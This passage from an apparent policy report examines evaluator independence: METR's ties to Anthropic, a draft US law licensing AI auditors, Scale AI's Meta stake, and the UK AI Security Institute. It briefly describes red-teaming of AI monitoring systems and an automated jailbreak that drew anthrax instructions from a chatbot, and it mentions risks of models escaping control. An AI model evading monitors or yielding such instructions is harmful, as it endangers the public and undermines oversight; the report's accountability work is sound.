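Epoch addresses the concern about outlook by staying out of debates over AI policy. Epoch AI's *Support us* says the organization does not lobby or advocate a particular position, although its staff hold various opinions. It has also worked with government agencies in several countries. Staff movement played no visible part in the FrontierMath dispute.

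### METR's donors and free computing

METR refuses the kind of payment Epoch accepted, stating that it has never taken funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Its supporters include TED's Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also receives government money from the UK's AI Security Institute and through a small contract with the European AI Office.

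METR also has far more money than most government testers. In August 2026, METR reported in its *Updates* that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. That is seven times CAISI's yearly appropriation, although donors may spread the money over several years. METR lists 25 technical staff besides its leaders, close to the 28 to 30 that CAISI's 2026 budget could support.

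METR's rule on company money still has two gaps. First, METR uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers. Companies charge for use of their models by the token, a small piece of text, so free tokens are worth money. METR could now afford to buy more of its own, which would remove a tie that a contracting officer would probably have to examine. Second, the donation rule on METR's website mentions employees of AI companies but not people who own shares in them. A government client would want METR to check whether any large donor owns such shares.

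METR publishes a conflict-of-interest policy under which it tries to reduce conflicts and discloses any that remain in its reports on companies. It also keeps some relationships confidential. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, from public to "internally siloed." This confidentiality policy covers METR's funding and its relations with AI laboratories as well as technical data. Developers are unlikely to share secrets with an evaluator that leaks, and two security incidents in 2026 gave them reason to worry. In one, attackers stole METR's access key for public models, though METR believes they got no sensitive information. Still, a government sponsor could not assess METR's conflicts unless it could also see the confidential relationships.

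People move easily between METR and related organizations. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has written that METR must compete with AI laboratories for staff because it needs people who understand the latest safety research. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, later became CAISI's head of AI safety. If CAISI had to judge METR's work, its best-qualified reviewer might be someone who helped create METR.

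A reviewer can also be asked to assess work by someone who once helped lead one of its funders. In 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million for the Alignment Research Center, which then included METR. Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders at the time, had by 2025 co-authored *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which METR had agreed to review. A three-year-old grant to a parent organization would rarely amount to an organizational conflict, but a sponsor should know about the connection and probably accept it.

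### What Anthropic showed METR

METR's most important tie to AI developers is access, and the terms of that access changed during 2026. On October 20, METR published a review of how Anthropic had assessed the risk that its models would act against their developers' intentions. On November 5, it published a study of whether AI was speeding up research at the company. The table compares the terms of access for the two projects.

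| | October review | November study |
|---|---|---|
| What METR used | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal data, about 15 interviews and the private version of the risk report |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto the review or redact any part of it | To redact any non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reported in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they made small changes, mostly to wording, after hearing from Anthropic, but did not change any conclusions. They thought the company was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough. They also called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Anthropic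 could have blocked the review but allowed it to be published with that criticism.

Five days earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced that the company was giving METR staff "employee-like access." Akinai Kanehiro (2026), the editor of a Japanese news site, reported that six METR staff received company hardware, a place to work and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of METR's risk analysis. Anthropic wants its evaluators to have expertise and independence, and it takes independence to mean holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally.

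About two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the November study for 11 weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment and used Anthropic's free tokens mostly to analyze data. METR saw training measurements, benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing and headcount, and forecasts for future models. METR called this access "unprecedented" in a passage of the study quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

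Anthropic could still refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR therefore relied on Anthropic's records and interviews with its employees. After its 2025 review of Anthropic, METR had acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the process. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did so, but a government client would want some way to test the records.

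Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of an index designed by Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Progress on that index was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

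Outsiders can argue about the index, but they cannot see much of the other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative." Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to say when redactions affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It admitted that readers had to trust its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

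Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that the redactions made the study harder to check but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details. The company's interest in secrecy and the danger of speeding up its rivals are both plausible reasons, and outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered.

Formal rights were a poor guide to what the public would see. Anthropic had more power over the October review than over the November study, but it removed nothing from the review and a great deal from the study, presumably because the study contained much more that a competitor could use. METR's work with four companies earlier in the year was easier to publish in full. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

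### Whether access made METR lenient

METR has repeatedly criticized Anthropic, the company that gives it the most access. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim about the risks of automated AI research, partly because a staff survey was too small and poorly framed. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but that those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

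This is good evidence that access has not stopped METR from voicing criticism, but weaker evidence of what METR would do under pressure, because Anthropic responded to the criticism by offering more access. METR would face a harder test if a company ended its access after a bad review, and other evaluators would see what happened.

METR's shared outlook with Anthropic might push it in the opposite direction from its dependence on access. METR believes that humanity could lose control of AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, so a finding that research had sped up supported an argument he was already making. METR may well be right, and the range it gave was wide. But a reviewer who looked only for leniency toward the company would miss the possibility that METR and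 Anthropic were both too ready to believe that research had sped up. The FAR's definition does not cover that risk, and the best protection is probably a second reviewer who starts out skeptical.

If METR did the same work as a federal contractor, its free tokens and its dependence on access would both need a written analysis and perhaps a mitigation plan. The agency could pay for the computing and ask CAISI to negotiate access. If METR ran an FFRDC, Anthropic's right to redact would be another problem, because an FFRDC must disclose its affairs to its sponsor. Anthropic could keep evidence out of a public report, but hiding it from the agency that judges the work would be hard to justify.

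### The case for close ties

An evaluator with no ties to developers might be impartial but of little use. Outsiders can test released models, but they cannot see the unreleased ones a company already uses internally. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version of its report was less certain. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate just below two and described that estimate as more likely too high than too low, but it also said a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. An evaluator without access would have seen only the more reassuring public version.

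Evaluators with access can also find practical weaknesses. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Later that year, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, did the same at OpenAI and also found new problems. Someone who had never worked with such systems would probably have spent much of the three-week Anthropic test learning how they work.

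Apollo Research, another evaluator, goes further and argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be "fairly compensated for their work," as in older industries, as part of building a healthy market for evaluation. Payment could support more evaluators than charity can, and it would free them from donors' priorities. Companies pay their own financial auditors, but those auditors have settled accounting standards, and regulators can punish them for bad work.

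AI evaluation has nothing comparable yet. Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that the field cannot develop safety standards if it must rely on "opaque judgment." Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. Six weeks later, her colleagues published a study whose best evidence readers could not see.

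The case for giving evaluators access to developers is much stronger than the case for letting developers pay them. METR obtained detailed internal data from Anthropic without taking its money. OpenAI's money gave Epoch a larger budget but no special insight into OpenAI's models, and Epoch didn't need to give OpenAI the solutions to write good mathematics problems. A government buying evaluations could pay the evaluator itself, let it work closely with the developer and keep the test answers away from the developer.

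That would still leave the developer free to withdraw access. METR explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that its early tests for Anthropic, OpenAI and others were informal, and that it wanted arrangements with firm commitments to access. The October 2026 terms are a large step in that direction, but Anthropic can still change them. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the company and read the full study. CAISI could take a less confrontational approach and ask Anthropic to show a few CAISI staff the redacted evidence in confidence. Those staff could then tell the public whether the evidence supports METR's conclusion, without revealing the evidence itself.

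## The draft US law on licensing independent AI auditors

Anthropic decides how much METR sees, because no federal law requires an AI developer to open its records to an outside evaluator. Two members of the House proposed such a law in June 2026. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft, would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), an outside auditor licensed by CAISI's director under section 112.

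The government would not be buying these audits, so the FAR's conflict rules would not apply. The draft has its own independence rules, which are broader than the FAR's in some ways and vaguer in others. It also gives CAISI's director a harder technical judgment to make than any FFRDC sponsor faces.

### What an auditor would do

The draft law would require "large frontier developers" to hire an IVO within a year of its enactment, and the IVO would then audit them every six months. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

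Each developer would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. As part of the audit, the IVO would check whether the developer follows its framework and judge whether the framework is good enough. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must happen in one of three ways: the model helps someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, it carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or it escapes the control of its developer or user.

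METR has had to negotiate for access, but the draft would require a developer to give its IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The developer could set only narrow security rules, and the IVO would describe any significant limits in its report. Refusing access could cost the company up to $1 million a day. The report would go to CAISI's director, who could also demand the evidence behind it, so a company could keep a trade secret from the public but not from the agency judging the audit.

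### The independence rules

The draft has five main safeguards against conflicts of interest:

- Before granting a license, the director must find that the applicant has "demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry."
- IVOs must report their funding sources and how they earn revenue.
- They must audit their own staff and leadership for independence.
- The official responsible for each audit must sign a statement that the IVO is free from conflicts of interest.
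- The director must revoke a license after finding that a material change has compromised the IVO's independence.

The first rule is broader than anything in the FAR, which covers a contractor's other ties when they could bias a particular piece of work. An evaluator that earned most of its income from Google might be able to audit OpenAI under a FAR-style mitigation plan, but the draft could disqualify it at the outset for depending on the industry.

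Taken literally, the rule would exclude everyone, since developers would be the IVOs' customers. CAISI would have to write regulations that separate acceptable audit fees from other income. The draft also leaves the definition of a conflict of interest to regulation, so the signed statement has no fixed meaning yet. The draft sets no limit on how much an IVO can earn from one developer. It also doesn't settle whether an IVO's staff could own shares in AI companies, how soon an auditor could take a job with a client, or whether free use of a company's models counts as funding.

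An IVO with Anthropic as its only large client would have trouble meeting Anthropic's own standard, which rules out evaluators that depend financially on the company. METR refuses money from AI companies, so to work as an IVO it would have to change that policy or pay for the audits with donations.

The self-audits are the weakest of the five safeguards, because organizations would be checking themselves for conflicts of interest. The draft bars auditors from knowingly misrepresenting their findings, but it sets fines only for developers. A dishonest IVO would risk losing its license, and perhaps prosecution under general laws on false statements to the government.

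If a model that an IVO had audited caused a catastrophe, the IVO would be immune from claims for the loss. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organizations would accept the risk of being sued over a disaster with thousands of victims. But the threat of lawsuits is one of the main reasons financial auditors are careful, and without it, CAISI would have to rely mostly on licensing to keep IVOs careful.

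### The company hires its auditor

The developer would choose its IVO from those with a license. Section 112 doesn't stop the developer from replacing an IVO after a harsh report, or require it to explain why. An IVO would also have to tell the US attorney general within seven days if a developer's violation poses an imminent catastrophic risk. That would be hard for an IVO to do, because the developer it reports is its client and could later replace it.

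Public companies pay their financial auditors too, and the accounting scandals of the early 2000s showed the danger. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned large consulting fees from the company. In 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which moved the choice of auditor from executives to a committee of independent directors. It also barred audit firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit, made lead partners rotate every five years, and created a board to inspect the firms. In Section 112, CAISI is the rough equivalent of that board. The director could probably add partner rotation and a ban on consulting through the conflict regulations.

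Even with those rules, AI auditors would depend more on each client than accounting firms do. A large accounting firm has so many clients that it can lose one without serious harm. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who supports the plan, said that a later version of the draft law would cover only a "handful of companies" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). If three auditors split the work for six developers equally, each would have two clients and would lose half its audit income if one left.

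Reformers in other fields have proposed stronger remedies. In 2010, Senator Al Franken proposed that a board assign credit rating agencies to certain new securities, so that banks could not shop for a generous rating. The Senate approved the plan, but the final law required a study instead, and regulators never adopted the plan.

The best evidence for assigning auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some factories. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut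 their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each helped. It is also much easier to recheck a smokestack's emissions than a judgment about whether an AI model could escape control. Still, regulators in other fields could also assign auditors and pay them from pooled fees. The draft already lets CAISI charge fees to large developers and IVOs, but only to recover CAISI's own costs. Congress could extend the fees to pay for the audits and let CAISI choose the auditor.

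Requiring AI developers to rotate auditors would be a smaller change. The European Union generally requires large listed companies to switch audit firms after ten years, although member countries can allow longer. In AI the limit would have to be much shorter, perhaps two years. But each new IVO would need time to learn the developer's systems, and with only a few licensed auditors, a developer could soon run out of choices. Rotation also wouldn't stop a developer from dismissing its auditor early.

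CAISI's director could order an extra audit to reproduce an IVO's findings. This would be a useful check, but the developer would again "obtain" the audit, and the draft does not require the developer to use a different IVO. CAISI would need to add that requirement to its regulations.

### Judging the auditors

An applicant for a license would have to give CAISI a plan describing its benchmarks, its methods, how it would check that a developer had fixed any problems, and how it would keep up with new technology. The director could approve the plan only after finding every element adequate to ensure that the audited models reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" in each category of risk.

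The draft law's test is much stricter than the FAR's expertise condition, because the director has to reach a technical conclusion about each applicant. But as with an FFRDC, nobody outside the agency checks that its staff know enough to do this.

The standard is difficult to apply. Mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model would bring $5 billion in benefits but could cause a $1 trillion disaster. It passes if the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, which makes the expected loss $1 billion, but fails if the chance is 1 in 100, which makes it $10 billion. There is no settled way to tell which probability is right for a new model. An auditor that wanted to keep its client could choose the lower figure without lying, and CAISI would need excellent specialists to challenge it.

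The director could call panels of experts on particular risks to advise on issuing and revoking licenses. A panel of biologists, for example, could supply knowledge that CAISI doesn't need every day. But many of the best-qualified people work for developers or for organizations that might want to become IVOs. The draft sets no conflict-of-interest rules for the panels, though federal ethics rules might cover their members.

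CAISI would have to keep monitoring IVOs after licensing them. The director would have to revoke a license on finding that new technology had made the IVO's methods obsolete, even if the IVO had done nothing wrong. This is a good rule for a field in which a test can become too easy within a year, and it is far more demanding than the review of an FFRDC every five years. But it could be hard to enforce. If only two or three IVOs existed, revoking one license might leave a developer without an auditor, so the director would be tempted to decide that the old methods were still good enough.

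Another ground for revocation could discourage IVOs from reporting honestly. The director would have to revoke an IVO's license after finding that models "verified by the IVO" had failed to reach acceptable levels of mitigation. If "verified" only means "audited," an IVO that reported a dangerous model could lose its license because the developer ignored the warning.

Outsiders could do little to help CAISI spot poor audits. The audit reports would be exempt from public records requests, and the draft requires CAISI to publish only summaries that combine findings from several audits.

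### What $100 million would buy

The draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 through 2029, ten times its present appropriation and five times what H.R. 9363 would authorize. That would support about 220 people under the Institute for Progress's cost model. The Commerce Secretary could also hire any number of better-paid experts, while H.R. 9363 would allow 15. Fees could add to the budget without further action by Congress.

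That would probably be enough for the routine reviews. If six companies qualified, CAISI would receive 12 regular audit reports a year. If two specialists in each of the three risk categories spent four weeks on every report, the reviews would take 288 person-weeks, or a year's work for about six full-time employees. Licensing, expert panels and extra audits would add to this, but even 30 people would be a small part of a staff of 220.

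But the same money would have to pay for everything else CAISI does. Running the IVO system is one of 27 duties that the draft gives the center, along with testing foreign models, examining the supply chain for computer chips and listing occupations that need AI training. CAISI would also have to handle developers' incident reports. A director could easily spend the $100 million without building a strong licensing team.

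Time would be a bigger problem than money at first. The Commerce Secretary would have 60 days to establish the center in law and another three months to appoint a director. If the Secretary used all that time, the director would have about seven months to write the regulations, take public comments, review applications and issue licenses before developers had to hire an IVO. Federal hiring is so slow that many of the new experts would arrive after CAISI had made its first licensing decisions. Unless Congress renewed it, Section 112 would expire three years after enactment, leaving time for only about four rounds of audits.

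### Scale AI and Meta

Scale AI is a useful test of the independence rules because its ownership changed soon after the government's CAISI named it the first approved outside evaluator in February 2025. The company sells training data and testing services to AI developers. Developers could have Scale test their models and choose whether to share the results with CAISI.

Four months later Meta, which develops its own AI models, invested about $14.3 billion in Scale for a 49 percent nonvoting stake. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work but stayed on Scale's board. Google and OpenAI, which compete with Meta, moved to cut back their business with Scale.

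CAISI kept working with Scale, which published their joint chemistry benchmark, DualChem, in October 2026. It is unclear whether Scale ever tested a developer's model under the 2025 arrangement.

If the draft had been law in early 2025, Scale might not have received a license. Many of its important customers were AI developers, and it was selling them material for building the models it would have audited. A director who took independence from the industry seriously would have refused the license, though one who judged independence only by ownership could have granted it.

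In that second case, Scale should have lost its license over Meta's investment. A 49 percent stake and a board member running a developer's AI program are a material change by any sensible reading, and the deal was too public for CAISI to miss. But the director would still have had to make a formal finding, and Scale could have disputed it because Meta's stake carried no voting rights. The draft defines corporate affiliates by control. If CAISI used the same definition in its conflict regulations, Scale could have claimed that Meta was only an investor.

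A smaller private deal would be harder to catch. The draft requires IVOs to report their funding sources but sets no reporting schedule and does not specifically mention changes of ownership. CAISI could fix this with a regulation requiring IVOs to report any new investment from an AI developer within a few days.

The draft would not have covered DualChem, because writing a benchmark for CAISI is not an audit under section 112. But the work raises a similar concern, since Meta owns nearly half of Scale, which helped write the benchmark, and a government tester might want to run it on Meta's models. There is no sign that Meta has seen the questions, and CAISI could use a separate set for Meta's models. If Scale applied for an IVO license, CAISI would also have to judge whether its own partner is independent.

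### Responses and the July bill

Much of the opposition to the draft focused on a provision that would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, rather than on auditors. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption of state law a "non-starter," according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that labor unions and consumer advocates were also among the critics.

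Others disagreed about whether the draft was too weak or too strict. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and the House Democrats' commission on AI found it inadequate, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies. Some in the industry also opposed the draft, and many observers doubted that it would get out of committee, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

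On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced the auditing plan in a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; Obernolte, 2026). The bill kept most of the independence rules, the immunity from lawsuits and the developer's right to choose its auditor, but made several changes.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hire an IVO | Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
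| Who licenses IVOs | CAISI's director | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Deadline for hiring an IVO | One year after enactment | Generally one year after the first license for an IVO with room for a client |
| Publication of audit reports | Not required | Developer publishes a redacted copy |
| Outside review of IVOs' independence | None | Yearly GAO report |

Several of these changes are improvements. Published reports would let outside experts look for weak audits. GAO would have to recommend ways to protect IVOs' independence, which could bring assignment or pooled fees back into the discussion. The bill also protects the license of an IVO that warned a developer about a problem and recommended an adequate fix.

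The July bill adds a separate yearly compliance audit for a larger group of developers. The auditor would not need a license, but neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the results. Meta owns nearly half of Scale, so it could not hire Scale as its auditor. OpenAI, a rival of Meta, apparently could, because the rule covers only ties between the auditor and the company it audits.

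The bill is weaker on government expertise. The new under secretary would have to make the same finding about every element of an IVO's plan, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists no authorization to replace the draft's $100 million. The bill's registration fee would cover only the cost of registering developers. Unless Congress paid for new staff, the under secretary would probably have to rely on CAISI's.

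Supporters see private auditors as a way around that shortage. *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the bill would draw on the greater capacity and competitive incentives of private specialists, while Commerce set the licensing criteria. The advocacy group Fathom also welcomed the prospect of a competitive market. Competition could produce better tests if developers wanted the most rigorous auditor, perhaps to reassure customers, but it would produce worse ones if they wanted the easiest. The licensing office would need enough expertise to notice if tests were getting worse.

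The House referred H.R. 9925 to its energy and science committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). As of early December, H.R. 9925 does not appear to have become law, and it will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027 unless it is enacted first.

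## The UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute

The American bills would rely on private auditors partly because the Commerce Department has few AI experts. Britain instead hired experts into its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models and has more than 100 technical staff. Britain also funds the Alan Turing Institute, a charity that does AI research outside government. In 2025 a minister told the charity to change direction.

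### Six times the money, or nine

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the AI Security Institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when Andy Burnham's new government decided to disband the department. A minister told the House of Lords that the institute would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*.

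The AI Security Institute receives £66 million a year in funding, according to its *About* page. DSIT (2026) reported in July that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and signed access agreements with the major developers.

Published comparisons with CAISI differ because they count different things. The table compares £66 million ($88 million at about $1.33 to the pound) with three versions of CAISI's annual budget.

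| CAISI's budget | Amount | British budget as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 appropriation plus half its loan | $15 million | 5.9 |
| 2026 appropriation alone | $10 million | 8.8 |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million | 3.3 |

Counting the loan, Transformer put the British institute's budget at "almost six times" CAISI's, which is the fairest figure for 2026. Now that the loan has ended, the multiple is closer to nine unless Congress gives CAISI more. A New York Times article, reprinted in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, cited £360 million of British backing alongside CAISI's $10 million for the year. The resulting ratio of 48 to 1 overstates the gap because £360 million is about five and a half years of the British budget.

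The institute's lead over CAISI is smaller in staff than in budget. Transformer put its staff at more than three times CAISI's, which fits the estimate that CAISI can afford about 30 technical staff. The institute spends some of the rest of its budget on outside researchers. It also has priority access to public computing projects worth more than £1.5 billion, so comparing budgets alone probably understates its advantage.

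In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). It is unclear how many years that money has to cover.

### Pay and hiring

Staff below senior leadership at the AI Security Institute can earn up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. The top of the normal US federal pay scale in Washington is almost the same, so higher pay does not explain why Britain has hired more testers than CAISI.

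Ordinary civil service salaries are much lower than that figure, so the AI Security Institute adds a "technical talent allowance" to the standard salary. In its *Research Scientist* advertisement, a Level 6 scientist earns £125,000 to £135,000, of which £68,770 is base salary. The employer's pension contribution, 28.97 percent of the base, is worth about £20,000 more. For the institute's top scientific post, its *Chief Research Officer* advertisement offered £230,000 to £240,000 in June 2026.

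The AI Security Institute has not solved its pay problem. In mid-2026 it was recruiting an official, at a salary of £44,620, to work on retention and "non-standard reward approaches." The advertisement, *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, called these top priorities for the institute's leaders.

Speed and nationality rules probably help recruitment more than pay does. British departments must normally recruit through fair and open competition, but the law lets an independent regulator, the Civil Service Commission, make exceptions. In 2024 the institute told the Commission that the people it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (Civil Service Commission, 2026) describes the "class approvals" the two then tried. The Commission approves a type of role and a way of recruiting for it, and the institute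 can then appoint a small number of people within those limits. Candidates must pass technical and behavioral interviews. The Commission monitors the appointments and publishes the exceptions it grants for senior posts. It was satisfied enough to raise the institute's allowance and offer the method to other organizations.

The AI Security Institute opens its technical jobs to almost all nationalities, according to its *Careers* page, while CAISI employs only US citizens. Security clearance is a partial obstacle because the more common levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who has just arrived from California may therefore be unable to see intelligence relevant to a test.

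Closed recruitment can produce a staff who are too alike in outlook. Experts in a small field tend to recommend people they know, and a technical interview tests whether candidates can attack a model but not whether they share the existing team's assumptions. The regulator checks how the institute hires, but it would take other specialists to notice this problem.

### Attacking a chatbot

In a spring 2026 evaluation, four of the institute's experts tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. They asked for the ingredients in several ways, and the model refused. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, until it produced a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The institute shares such findings with the developer, which tries to fix the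 weakness and reports back.

Someone has to write the attack program, and a person who knows the biology has to judge whether the model's instructions would work, since useless instructions are a much less serious failure, even if they are confidently worded. A contractor could do both jobs, but an official who had never tried to break a model would find it hard to tell whether the model was safe or the testers had made too little effort, because the contractor would report in either case that the safeguards held.

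The institute also measures whether models can complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Anthropic and OpenAI models recently did it much faster. In April the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

Having its own results lets Britain check other governments' work. The AI Security Institute found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched the hacking skills of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. CAISI similarly found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind in cybersecurity. It put DeepSeek's model further behind, perhaps because its test relied on a single hacking benchmark. Two testing teams can compare methods to find out why their results differ, but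 a government that has bought only one contractor's report has no second result to compare it with.

### Who judges the grants

The AI Security Institute also funds research outside government. Its £27 million Alignment Project, funded by governments, charities and companies, supports work on making AI systems behave as people intend. The first round drew more than 800 applications. According to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute assessed each application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. Its staff helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won grants.

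A second program, the Challenge Fund, gives universities and non-profits £50,000 to £200,000 per project. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page, each shortlisted applicant refines the bid with a "research sponsor" from the institute. Winners attend regular progress meetings, and the institute normally pays them monthly for completed work, based on milestone reports, so it can stop paying quickly if a project stalls.

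Meeting a milestone shows that researchers did the work they promised, but not that the work is correct. The institute depends on its own scientists to judge that. It has plenty of them, with more than 100 technical staff for 60 alignment projects, a far better ratio than CAISI would have at the proposed National AI Laboratory. The institute's weak point is objectivity, because a research sponsor who helped write a proposal will want the project to succeed.

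One of the 60 grants went to LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded. Bengio also sits on the institute's advisory board. Nothing suggests that he influenced the award, and a fund that excluded every adviser's organization would lose some of the best applicants. But it is unclear what rule the institute follows when an adviser's organization applies for a grant.

Contracts come under a different law, the Procurement Act 2023, which requires public bodies to identify and reduce conflicts of interest in the purchases it covers. They must exclude a supplier if a conflict gives it an unfair advantage that the public body cannot avoid in any other way. The act mostly concerns people on the buyer's side, such as an official who owns shares in a bidder. The act has no close equivalent to the US Federal Acquisition Regulation's rule on contractors whose other business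 could bias their advice, so the institute would have to write that protection into each contract.

### Ties to the companies it tests

Many of the AI Security Institute's leaders came from the AI industry. Ian Hogarth, its chair, was an early investor in Anthropic. He sold his stake after he joined the institute, and the company's value later rose enormously. Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team before becoming the institute's chief technology officer. In September 2026 she became vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

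Selling the shares, as Hogarth did, is the best way to remove the conflict. Civil servants must declare interests that could conflict with their duties. It is less clear what rules the institute applies to junior staff, such as whether a tester who recently left OpenAI may work on OpenAI's models.

People also move from government to AI companies. Sunak became a senior adviser to Anthropic after leaving office. The official *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* described his dealings with the company as prime minister as limited, and found no suggestion that he had acted in office in expectation of the job. It counted one roundtable with Anthropic, in May 2023, which is apparently the Downing Street meeting to which the New York Times traced the institute's founding. In September 2026, the Commons science committee raised concerns about Matt Clifford, who had taken a lobbying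 role at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a government research funder, according to a letter on the UK Parliament website. ARIA is one of the Alignment Project's backers.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also help fund the AI Security Institute's support for outside research. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Because the money doesn't pay for the institute's testers, it creates less pressure than a fee for a test would, but it still gives the institute a reason to stay on good terms with a company whose products it attacks in tests. The wider government has a bigger stake, because OpenAI and Anthropic have offered a planned government laboratory for AI and biosecurity up to £200 million in free use of their models.

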